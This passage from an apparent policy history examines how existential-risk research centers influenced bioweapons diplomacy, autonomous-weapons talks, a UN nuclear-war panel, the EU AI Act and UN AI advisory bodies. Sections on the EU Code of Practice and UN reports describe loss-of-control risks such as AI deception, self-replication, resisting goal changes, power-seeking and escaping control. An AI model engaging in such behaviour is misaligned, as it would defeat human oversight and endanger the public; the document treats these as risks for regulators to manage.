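The FHI researchers contributed mainly through their writing. In a 2017 paper, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie argued that preventing extinction could be a better use of money than preventing smaller outbreaks, even on conservative estimates. Gregory Lewis, Millett and colleagues then wrote about information hazards, where publishing true information, such as a way to make a virus more dangerous, helps someone do harm.

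In 2020 Lewis, Cassidy Nelson, Millett and colleagues argued for genetic engineering attribution, which uses clues in a germ's DNA to work out which laboratory probably engineered it. If it works, a government that suspects an attack could gather evidence without inspecting anyone's factories, which would suit a treaty that has no inspectors. It would not help with natural germs or unused weapons. Nelson later moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and worked mainly on UK policy.

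At CSER, Catherine Rhodes and Lalitha Sundaram worked more on how to govern biotechnology. Rhodes and Millett took part in a 2017 horizon scan that identified 20 emerging issues in biological engineering, and Sundaram and Nelson joined them for a second in 2020. In these scans, experts propose issues, score them privately, discuss the results and score them again. The scans showed how a group of scientists could do the kind of review that the BWC lacked, though they weren't official exercises under the treaty.

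CSER and FHI had a small presence at the August 2018 expert meetings. The official participant list for the first meeting (United Nations, 2018) includes one person from CSER (Sundaram), one from FHI (Lewis) and seven from Johns Hopkins. Neither CSER nor FHI held any of the ten side events that the BWPP reports describe over the first five days. Governments and international bodies held most of them, Johns Hopkins held one, and science academies held another.

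FHI had more influence over the agenda that November, at a private meeting it organized with Johns Hopkins and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. The meeting took place at Wilton Park, a conference center run by an agency of the UK Foreign Office. Wilton Park's *Powerful actor, high impact bio-threats* (2019) records 42 participants, and NTI reports that they came from 13 countries and brainstormed ways to reduce "global catastrophic biological risks". No public source links a later government decision to the meeting.

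Specialists from seven institutions, including Johns Hopkins, Georgetown, Bradford and King's College London, drafted the joint NGO statement that December. CSER was among the 15 institutions that endorsed it, but FHI was not. Most of the groundwork was much older. The previous year's statement, reproduced in The Trench's *BTWC Meeting 2017* (2017), includes thanks to Graham Pearson for coordinating the NGOs for 20 years. Older groups were sometimes absent too. In August 2026, Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) announced that the scientists' movement had returned to such meetings after a decade away.

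### What became of the proposals

Outside scientists focused most on a proposal for a standing process to review new science. Members formally review the treaty only about every five years, while biology changes much faster. The December 2018 statement called for "systematic scientific advice", and participants in CSER's 2023 workshop suggested that academics and NGOs could help design or run the process.

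Governments had been working on the idea of a structured review for years. The chair's summary in the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on review of developments* (2019) mentions multiple working papers since 2011 and broad support for such a review. Academies of science later went further than the centers by testing one. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes how experts from all five UN regional groups met in Trieste in February 2024 and simulated an advisory meeting, with AI as the trial topic.

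Toby Ord's recommendations in *The Precipice* would have let the Biological Weapons Convention's staff investigate suspected breaches and raised its budget to $80 million, roughly that of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Proposal | Support from the centers | Others who wanted it | 2022 review conference | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular science review | CSER endorsed the 2018 call for scientific advice | Many governments, science academies, older specialist groups | Sent to a working group | Details partly negotiated, not yet adopted |
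| Much larger staff and budget | Ord: $80 million a year | Other NGOs, mostly asking for reliable funding | One new post | No increase on that scale |
| Power to investigate breaches | Ord | Many governments and specialists since the 1990s | Sent to the working group | Still under discussion |
| Bigger role for outside scientists | Participants in CSER's workshop | Science academies, NTI | No new formal role | Experts consulted on the design of the science review |

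Members at the 2022 conference couldn't agree on the customary review of each article, partly because of a dispute over Russian allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. The conference's main result was a working group on seven topics, including science, verification and international assistance. The *UK national statement at the Ninth Review Conference* credits Canada and the Netherlands with proposing the group.

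In December 2024 Russia blocked agreement on both science advice and international cooperation, according to Portside. Talks resumed, and by August 2026 delegates had made progress on details such as how often a science body would report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes their continuing disagreement over transfer controls, which determine when a state may refuse to export biological materials and equipment. The group's final week of talks opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to agree on a report for the next review conference, in 2027.

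If members create a science body, the centers will probably have made almost no difference to that outcome, because so many governments and academies were already pressing for it. Another good brief wouldn't have helped much, since Russia's objections had little to do with a lack of expertise.

### Biological weapons as an existential risk

Warnings that biological weapons could end humanity predate the treaty. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg published *Biological Warfare and the Extinction of Man* in 1969. FHI's researchers added an argument about priorities that depends on counting future generations. If another trillion people would otherwise be born, a program that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves about a million lives on average. By this reasoning, officials should focus most on contagious engineered germs, even if an attack with anthrax or ricin is far more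 likely.

Specialists in biological weapons have reasons to resist a focus on very rare catastrophes. At the August 2018 meetings, the Netherlands judged that over the next five years an attacker was more likely to use a natural organism than an engineered one, and France agreed. Millett later argued to the House of Lords that some very rare events would do too much harm to ignore. He is right, but a ministry can't use that argument to decide how much to spend. Nobody can measure whether a program has lowered the risk by one in a million or one in a billion, and the program would be worth a thousand times more in the first case than in the second.

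A second objection is that making bioweapons takes hands-on expertise. In a 2014 paper on "myths" about synthetic biology, Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris argued that accounts of easy bioweapons ignore this and exaggerate terrorists' interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. But the Soviet program had thousands of trained staff and prepared smallpox, which is contagious, as a weapon. AI has also weakened the objection since 2014. In his December 2026 address, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, Guterres warned that new tools were making biology's destructive power more accessible. A state still has little reason to release a germ that would kill its own people, so the strongest case for worrying about extinction probably rests on accidents, reckless leaders or small groups that want everyone dead.

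Talking about extinction could itself do harm. The 2018 NGO statement warned that unsupported claims about secret weapons laboratories might make biological weapons seem worth pursuing. Vivid accounts of how a germ could end humanity carry a similar danger, which FHI researchers take seriously in their work on information hazards. But their caution has a drawback, because BWC members rely on openness about research to reassure one another.

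Many developing countries worry about restrictions on their access to technology. At the 2019 meeting, members stressed that possible misuse shouldn't become a pretext for such restrictions. Making the danger sound more catastrophic strengthens the case for the export controls these countries oppose. Existential-risk researchers can correctly reply that better disease surveillance and faster vaccines protect everyone, but that doesn't settle who gets access to the riskiest equipment.

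Some of the language did reach the chair's 2019 summary, which had no official status. The summary mentions "global catastrophic biological risks" in connection with an invited speaker's talk, and the only invited speaker on that agenda item was Nancy Connell of Johns Hopkins. Johns Hopkins researchers published the usual definition of the term in 2017. Rhodes (2020) quoted it in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, a talk for British Pugwash, so on this point CSER borrowed from Johns Hopkins.

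Guterres came even closer to the centers' definition of existential risk when he warned in December 2026 of "a catastrophe from which the world never recovers". Ord had advised his office on existential risk, so some influence is plausible. But a speechwriter could easily have written the phrase without Ord, and the warning didn't commit any government to anything.

### FLI and autonomous weapons

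In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers eventually signed the letter, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In 2017 FLI hosted a second letter, organized by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, in which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies urged governments to act.

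That November, FLI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to kill students and politicians. They showed it at the UN in Geneva during talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Paul Scharre, a US defense analyst, objected that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones for killing civilians and that defenders would find ways to stop them. Russell and three FLI colleagues replied that the technology was nearly available and that defenses might come too late. Drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine, which supports Russell and his colleagues' view of how fast the technology would spread. But soldiers have used them mostly against military targets, and often under human control.

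The campaign for a treaty predated FLI. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in 2013, and governments held their first expert meeting on the subject in Geneva in May 2014, the same month as FLI's launch event. FLI added the support of people who built AI. Their signatures made it harder for diplomats to treat the weapons as science fiction, and the film gave journalists something to show, but neither gave FLI any influence over the governments that mattered most.

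In Geneva on 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a treaty within a year (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*, 2026). Because all 128 parties had to agree, the final mandate calls for work "by consensus" on an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

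The decision is a commitment to negotiate and does not make any weapon illegal. FLI and many other campaigners deserve some credit for keeping the subject prominent. But FLI probably made little difference to the mandate, because the diplomatic process was under way before FLI did anything, and the seven governments did the bargaining.

### The UN panel on nuclear war

FLI also supported a much more modest proposal for a UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The UN's last major study of the subject dated from the 1980s, when scientists were first debating nuclear winter, the idea that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause worldwide famine. Computer models of the climate and food supplies have improved greatly since then.

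Ireland and New Zealand led the resolution in the General Assembly. In committee in November 2024, 144 states voted for it, 30 abstained and only Russia, France and the UK voted against. The General Assembly approved the panel that December, and Guterres appointed its 21 members in 2025. Their report is due in 2027.

This effort got further than the campaign on autonomous weapons, in that governments made a formal decision and carried it out. The voting rules explain much of the difference, because the General Assembly can create a panel by majority vote while the weapons convention needs consensus. The request was also far smaller, since a government can accept a study without giving up any weapons.

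FLI's most distinctive contribution was probably the roughly $4 million in grants it announced in 2023 for studies of nuclear war's effects, which could give the panel newer results to assess. But the panel would very likely exist without FLI, because scientists advising members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had also recommended a UN study that year, and Ireland and New Zealand had enough votes for it.

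The UK voted against the panel even though no government had received more advice from existential-risk researchers. The centers had helped to interest British officials in extreme risks at home, but that interest didn't extend to a study of the weapons the UK relies on for its own defense.

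## What happened to long-term AI risk in the EU's expert group and the AI Act?

At UN meetings, the centers' researchers could only advise the governments writing the texts. But Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both CSER and FLI, belonged to the group that wrote the European Union's first guidelines on AI.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, and it worked until 2020. It had to write voluntary ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and then recommend policies and investments to EU institutions and governments. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives an inside account by the group's former coordinator. The group's 52 members came from 28 countries and had nine months to finish the guidelines. They had to seek consensus before voting, and any member could refuse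 to sign and write a dissent instead.

Industry had the most seats. Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies such as Google, Nokia and Airbus in *No red lines*, plus three from lobby associations, against four experts in ethics. Tallinn had one seat, though the consensus rule gave a determined minority power out of proportion to its size.

### What CSER asked for

The group published a draft on 18 December 2018 and invited comments. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield replied for CSER. Most of their advice came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI within five years, which they had written with 24 other experts.

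In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft*, Avin and Belfield argued that "robustness" (coping with errors and attacks) and "safety" (not harming anyone) should remain separate requirements because researchers study them separately. They also listed methods that the draft had left out, including red teaming (having experts attack a system to find its weaknesses), confidential reporting of flaws, security features built into AI chips, protection for whistleblowers, and a risk assessment before researchers publish sensitive results. Their most ambitious idea was to monitor the inputs to AI, such as hardware and data, somewhat as inspectors monitor nuclear material.

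CSER's researchers did not comment on the draft's passage about long-term risk, even though the expert group had asked for views on it, and they criticized the "robot apocalypse" trope as a poor way to talk about AI. Perhaps they expected practical advice on security to have more influence. If so, judging by the final text, they were partly right. The group merged robustness and safety into one requirement, against their advice, but it did add red teams and "bug bounties", which pay outsiders to report flaws. Both were already standard practice in cybersecurity, and the group received more than 500 comments, so CSER can plausibly claim only some of the credit.

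FLI also influenced the draft indirectly. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* took five ethical principles from a project called AI4People, which had distilled them from six earlier documents, including FLI's 2017 Asilomar AI Principles. The Asilomar principles had called for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". AI4People's five principles were to do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, be fair and operate transparently.

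### How the long-term passage shrank

The December draft did contain a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns", which gave three examples. The first was artificial consciousness, which might create large amounts of suffering. The second was artificial moral agents, systems that reach their own moral judgments and act on them. The third was a general AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision, and that might stop sharing human values even if its designers had built them in carefully. The members thought such scenarios might be very unlikely but extremely harmful, and so worth spending some money to understand better. They also warned that the subsection was "highly controversial" and that they had not agreed on it.

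According to Smuha, the expert group's members kept arguing until the last hour of their last meeting. Nearly all of them accepted that long-term risks deserved study, but they disagreed about whether general AI and moral agents were such risks. The public comments split the same way.

The final guidelines of 8 April 2019 kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns. It mentions "unknown unknowns" and calls for regular assessments, but the three examples and their explanations no longer appear in the main text. According to a footnote, some consider general AI, artificial consciousness, moral agents and superintelligence to be examples of such concerns, while many others believe these are unrealistic. All 52 members, including Tallinn, signed the guidelines, and none wrote a dissent.

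Klöver and Fanta wrongly report that the section "disappeared completely", though what remained gave readers little idea of what the worry was. Their article relies heavily on Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group who had defended the passage. It includes an allegation that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in, but no response from either of them.

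Metzinger blamed industry more broadly. He called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best text of its kind in the world, in an op-ed excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He complained that the guidelines ignored long-term risks and served as decoration for an investment strategy. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, had helped Metzinger with some text late in the drafting. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) recalls that none of their work made it into the final version and says he shares Metzinger's disappointment.

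Industry pressure is a weaker explanation for the footnote than for other changes. The two people accused in the article of threatening to leave were academics, and Smuha writes that divisions over general AI often did not follow stakeholder groups at all. Floridi also had a sincere reason to object, having argued in a 2016 essay that truly intelligent machines were utterly implausible and a distraction from real problems. However, Google had funded some of his research, which he disclosed when he defended the guidelines in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. There he answered critics who thought the guidelines weak or unoriginal, but did not discuss the long-term passage.

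The Center for Data Innovation's *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the clearest argument from outside the group for deleting the long-term concerns. The think tank, which favors light regulation, considered them "closer to science fiction than science" and wanted a matching section on AI's speculative long-term benefits if they stayed. It also worried that an alarming tone would discourage Europeans from using AI and let China and the United States pull ahead. The request for a matching section is partly reasonable, but the draft already described the long-term risks as having a low probability.

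### The red lines

Metzinger's other complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. He and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando were assigned to draft them. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that pass as human. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, as a leading opponent of the term.

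The term was already being dropped before a draft was published. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, points out that an earlier leaked draft listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory", while the December version referred only to "critical concerns". In March 2019, slides by Metzinger (2019) for an event at the European Parliament stated that no non-negotiable red lines were left. The final guidelines tell developers not to proceed where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, but they don't name a use to which this applies.

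Although the expert group did not adopt these red lines, most of them later became law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring and, with exceptions, the police use of live facial recognition in public places. It also requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It does not restrict autonomous weapons, because it does not cover military uses. The three rules that became law have little to do with human survival, and civil-rights groups had campaigned on these issues for years, so they were not a victory for existential-risk research.

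The group helped move the EU towards binding rules. In its second report, in June 2019, it urged the Commission to explore regulation of the "critical concerns" and to consider compulsory checks on AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised legislation soon afterwards. But the Commission wrote its February 2020 White Paper, the outline of the future law, without direct input from the group. Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complain in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that they learned of its contents from the press.

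The Commission wanted strict rules only for "high-risk" uses in certain sectors. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's main criticism, which turned out to be a good one, was that software moves from one use to another and its risks change over time. A general-purpose model is the extreme case, because it can write code, give medical advice and grade exams.

### From uses to models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by intended use. It would ban a few uses, require checks for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and impose few or no rules on most others. It had no specific duties for a model without one intended use, so a company could train a very powerful model and leave legal responsibility with whichever customer used it for a high-risk task.

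FLI noticed this gap early. In comments to the Commission in August 2021, it asked for the law to cover increasingly general systems, for companies to consider harm to society at large as well as to individuals, and for a broader ban on manipulative AI. FLI's small European policy team then followed the negotiations for three years, meeting legislators and publishing a widely read newsletter on the Act. CSER took part earlier but less intensively. In 2020, Belfield and five colleagues responded to the consultation on the White Paper and supported compulsory assessments for high-risk systems.

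The elected European Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, had to agree on the law. Their treatment of general-purpose AI changed repeatedly.

| Date | Text | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific duties |
| November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia, then chairing the Council | Mostly exempt, unless someone gives it a regulated use |
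| December 2022 | Council position | Some high-risk duties if it could serve high-risk uses, with the details left for later |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Duties for all "foundation models", including reducing foreseeable risks |
| November 2023 | Paper by France, Germany and Italy | Company codes of conduct, initially without penalties |
| 2024 | Final law | Documentation and copyright duties for nearly all models, and safety duties for those with "systemic risk" |

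The dates suggest that ChatGPT explains only part of the change many people credit it with. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Council adopted its position six days later, but France had reversed the Slovenian exemption earlier that year, and national officials had settled the text in November. General-purpose AI was therefore already on course to be in the law in some form. ChatGPT probably explains why legislators went on to write separate rules for the models themselves, and why they cared enough to fight over those rules for most of 2023.

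FLI's claim to influence is therefore strongest for the period before ChatGPT, when few people in Brussels were discussing the subject. Even then, consumer groups and digital-rights organizations also objected to an exemption that would have shifted responsibility from large American developers to their European customers. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and the researcher Timnit Gebru, who are among the sharpest critics of the existential-risk movement, joined dozens of other experts in calling for the Act to cover general-purpose AI, because of harms such as bias and exploitative data practices. The demand is unlikely to have depended on FLI, since people who reject FLI's reasons also made it.

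The evidence of influence on Parliament is more direct. In April 2023, weeks after FLI's open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, 12 members of Parliament published a reply. They included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who were leading the work on the Act. They found parts of FLI's letter alarmist but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they promised rules tailored to such AI. Legislators seldom acknowledge an advocacy group so openly. But these members were already drafting rules for foundation models, so the letter probably helped them argue for those rules more than it changed their plans. Parliament adopted its position on the Act that June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

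Google and Microsoft pushed the other way, arguing that the duties should fall mainly on companies that put a model to a risky use. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. The most serious threat came late, in November 2023, when the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace binding rules for models with self-regulation. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. FLI campaigned against the proposal, as did many scientists and civil-society groups.

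The December 2023 compromise placed light duties on most developers and applied the strictest rules to a handful of the most capable models.

### What the law means by systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market. This effect can come from the models' wide reach or from the harm they could do to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". That last phrase is close to what FLI asked for in 2021, but it is too common to prove that FLI influenced the Act.

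The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token (word fragment) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, while one with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also add smaller models that seem just as capable.

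Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it before it trains a model. Researchers at GovAI, the former FHI team, had helped to popularize compute thresholds in a July 2023 paper on frontier AI, and the US government adopted a higher one that October. The centers' influence on this part of the Act probably came through the general debate about frontier AI rather than through a submission to the EU.

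Developers above the threshold must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The preamble to the Act gives examples of risks to look for, which include, besides help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, problems of human control and alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The expert group had moved very similar concerns into a footnote five years earlier. A preamble creates no duties of its own, but officials and courts use it to interpret the articles that do.

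### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act left the practical details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from nearly 1,000 participants and published on 10 July 2025. Existential-risk researchers were much closer to this drafting than Avin and Belfield had been in 2019. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of one working group. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had signed FLI's pause letter, chaired another group on technical ways to reduce risk.

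The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code's list of possible causes includes misalignment with human values, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals and power-seeking.

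For each risk, a company has to:

- describe scenarios in which the harm could happen, and test whether the model has the abilities or tendencies they require;
- compare the results with risk levels that it set in advance, and hold back or restrict the model if the risk is unacceptable;
- report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally before release;
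- bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

After release, the company must report serious incidents within fixed deadlines. It has five days to report a serious security breach, which can include a model making an unauthorized copy of itself outside the company's systems.

The second step is the weak point because the company decides how much risk of losing control of an AI system is acceptable, and the AI Office judges whether that decision is reasonable. For biological weapons, the company can ask specialists what a novice would need to know. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI system escaping control, so two careful companies could set very different limits and both comply.

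Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it meets the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

EU law now requires developers to manage systemic risk, and an official code treats loss of control as one of the main forms of that risk. This goes further than any policy change the centers could point to in the UK or at the UN. But legislators, national governments, companies, civil-society groups and the shock of ChatGPT all did more to create these duties than any single center. The researchers' contribution is easiest to see in the Code, which was drafted by people from AI safety research and names four risks that closely match the field's priorities. A code written mainly by consumer lawyers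 would probably have included a section on safety testing, but might well not have included one on power-seeking.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order companies to withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

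Other parts of the Act have been delayed. In November 2025, after industry and some governments complained that technical standards were late, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, which were due in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal did not change the core duties on systemic risk.

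## How much of the catastrophic-risk agenda did the United Nations take up?

Nearly every government belongs to the United Nations, which matters to people who worry about threats to all of humanity. But the UN can't pass a law like the AI Act, and few of its texts are binding. From 2020, these people found an unusually receptive Secretary-General in António Guterres, who was looking for ideas about AI and the long-term future.

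### Two openings in 2020

FLI became involved with the UN through digital policy. In 2019 a panel led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma had given Guterres recommendations, and UN staff set up discussion groups to help turn them into a plan, the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. "Champions" led each group, and the UN chose them for their experience, earlier contact with the panel and diversity (United Nations, 2020). FLI was a champion for AI, along with Finland, France, UNESCO, a UN data lab and the office of one of Guterres's advisers.

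According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), these champions recommended an advisory body on AI. It would help countries build the capacity to develop and use AI, bring in people missing from global discussions, and support the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education. None of these tasks concerns catastrophic risk, though FLI may have wanted more and settled for what its fellow champions would accept. Guterres included an advisory body in the Roadmap and created one in 2023. FLI can fairly claim part of the credit, but ChatGPT had made AI a prominent political issue by then, and Guterres would quite likely have created such a body anyway.

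The second opening was a short essay on existential risk by Toby Ord of FHI, which appeared in the UN Development Programme's 2020 *Human Development Report*. The report is best known for ranking countries by health, education and income, and that year's edition was about human pressure on the planet. Development ministries read it, and few of them would otherwise have come across Ord's work. The essay was a signed guest contribution, like the chapter that Beckstead and Ord had written for the UK's chief scientific adviser six years earlier, so it counts as a mention and doesn't show that the agency agreed with it.

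### "Our Common Agenda" and the Summit of the Future

In September 2021 Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a long list of proposals for reforming international cooperation. Its language was much closer to the centers' own. Guterres called for an effort to define and identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks", and argued that governments shouldn't wait for agreed definitions before acting. He also wanted the UN to represent people not yet born.

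Ord had advised Guterres's office on these subjects, so some influence is likely. But the report came out during a pandemic, and small island states had been calling climate change an existential threat for decades.

Guterres also meant something narrower by future generations than FHI did. He emphasized the roughly 11 billion people expected to be born this century, most of them in Africa and Asia. FHI's argument for putting extinction prevention first depends on the far larger number who might live over many thousands of years. If future generations are mainly people born before 2100, then providing schools, clean water and a stable climate helps them too, and it's much harder to show that preventing extinction should come first.

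Governments took up his proposals at the Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024. Four of them bear on catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | Guterres, 2021 | Governments, 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency platform | A way to bring governments, agencies and companies together, which any large enough crisis would trigger automatically | Asked Guterres to draft rules for convening temporary platforms, for governments to consider | Weakened |
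| Global risk report | A UN report on foresight and major risks every five years | Left to UN staff | Went ahead: the UN published a first report in 2025 |
| Envoy for future generations | An official to speak for people not yet born | "Took note" of the proposal | Weakened |
| Declaration on Future Generations | A statement of duties to them | Adopted it, with a review planned for 2028 | Adopted, but not binding |

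Of these proposals, the platform would have been the most useful in a catastrophe. In a fast-moving engineered pandemic, governments could lose weeks arguing about who should call a meeting and who should attend, and an automatic trigger would have avoided that argument. But many governments feared giving the Secretary-General a power he might use against their wishes. The proposal for an envoy fared little better, because it was only "taken note" of, which in UN drafting means neither approved nor rejected.

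The summit's main text, the *Pact for the Future*, begins with a warning about "rising catastrophic and existential risks". In 2014, no center could have expected this language to appear in a document that UN members adopted by consensus. But the Pact doesn't define the terms, so a diplomat from Tuvalu and a researcher from Oxford could both endorse that sentence while thinking of quite different dangers.

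### Who sat on the AI advisory body

Guterres convened his High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months from 26 October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, whom he selected from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations. Governments could nominate people, and anyone could answer a public call. He had to balance gender, age, region and expertise among the members, who served as individuals. The chairs were Carme Artigas, then a Spanish government minister for digital policy, and James Manyika of Google.

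*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, lists Jaan Tallinn among the body's members. He appears to be the only member who had founded or run an existential-risk center. At least one other member, the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng, shared the concern and had told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. Another member, Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies bias in AI, has criticized such warnings as a distraction.

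Tallinn and another member of the UN body, Virginia Dignum, had also sat on the EU's expert group. Unlike the EU group, the UN body published its reports as a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. Tallinn therefore had less power than in the EU group to insist on a passage about long-term risk, and his name on the final report is weak evidence of what he thought of it.

### What the experts worried about

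The office of Guterres's technology envoy surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries between 13 and 25 May 2024 to inform the final report. About half were from the UN's Western group, which includes the United States. Some 71% were concerned or very concerned that AI's harms would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months.

The experts also rated 14 kinds of harm. The most worrying were damage to the integrity of information (78% concerned or very concerned), governments' use of AI in armed conflict (75%), inequality from unequal control of AI (74%), and malicious use by criminals or terrorists (72%). Loss of human control came under "unintended autonomous actions", which ranked 13th at 42%. Unplanned interactions between AI systems, such as trading programs that together crash a market, ranked last at 38%.

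This result is weaker evidence against the centers' priorities than it appears, because the survey asked only about the next 18 months. An expert who was certain that humans would lose control of AI in 2035 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The period ended in November 2025, months before the summer 2026 security breach that a later UN panel treated as a warning about loss of control. The sample also wasn't random, since the envoy's office started with its own contacts and those of the advisory body, then invited more people from underrepresented regions.

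Experts from outside the Western group rated loss of control of AI at an average of 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.95 among Western experts. They gave higher ratings to most of the harms, but the gap for loss of control was the second largest. This is evidence against the common complaint that fear of losing control is a preoccupation of rich countries.

### From the interim report to the final one

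Members of the UN AI Advisory Body were more willing to discuss catastrophe in the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, published in December 2023. They acknowledged the concern that uncontrollable AI could pose "an existential threat to humanity", while noting the debate over how to assess such threats. They also wrote that they couldn't rule out "rogue AI escaping control".

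They then listed 15 jobs that one or more future institutions might do. One was to sort AI models by risk, with "untenable" as the highest class. Two others were to check compliance with international law and to maintain an emergency response capacity with "off-switches". They thought each of these two might take 36 months to set up.

In the final report, published in September 2024, the members chose to focus on near-term opportunities and risks. They attributed fears of extinction to some of the people they had consulted, and did not take a position on whether a utopian or dystopian future was more likely. They did not recommend off-switches, emergency capacity or a system for checking compliance.

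The members had been free to propose a new international agency in detail, since their terms of reference invited recommendations on its functions, form and timing. They decided against it for the time being. The case for an agency with powers to verify and enforce had not been made, they wrote, and governments had little appetite for an expensive new organization. They did describe what might change their minds:

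- the prospect that someone would develop AI systems that nobody could control or contain;
- the use of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the AI of 2024.

If that happened, an agency might set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and coordinate emergency responses. So the members kept several of the interim report's ideas, but as possibilities for later. The two documents also differ partly because in 2023 the members listed what a full system might eventually need, while in 2024 they asked what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

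Their position has an obvious weakness, which they partly admitted. They wrote that because AI moves so quickly, a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. A new agency also takes years to negotiate, and some of their conditions might become visible only once the danger was close. They proposed having experts keep watch.

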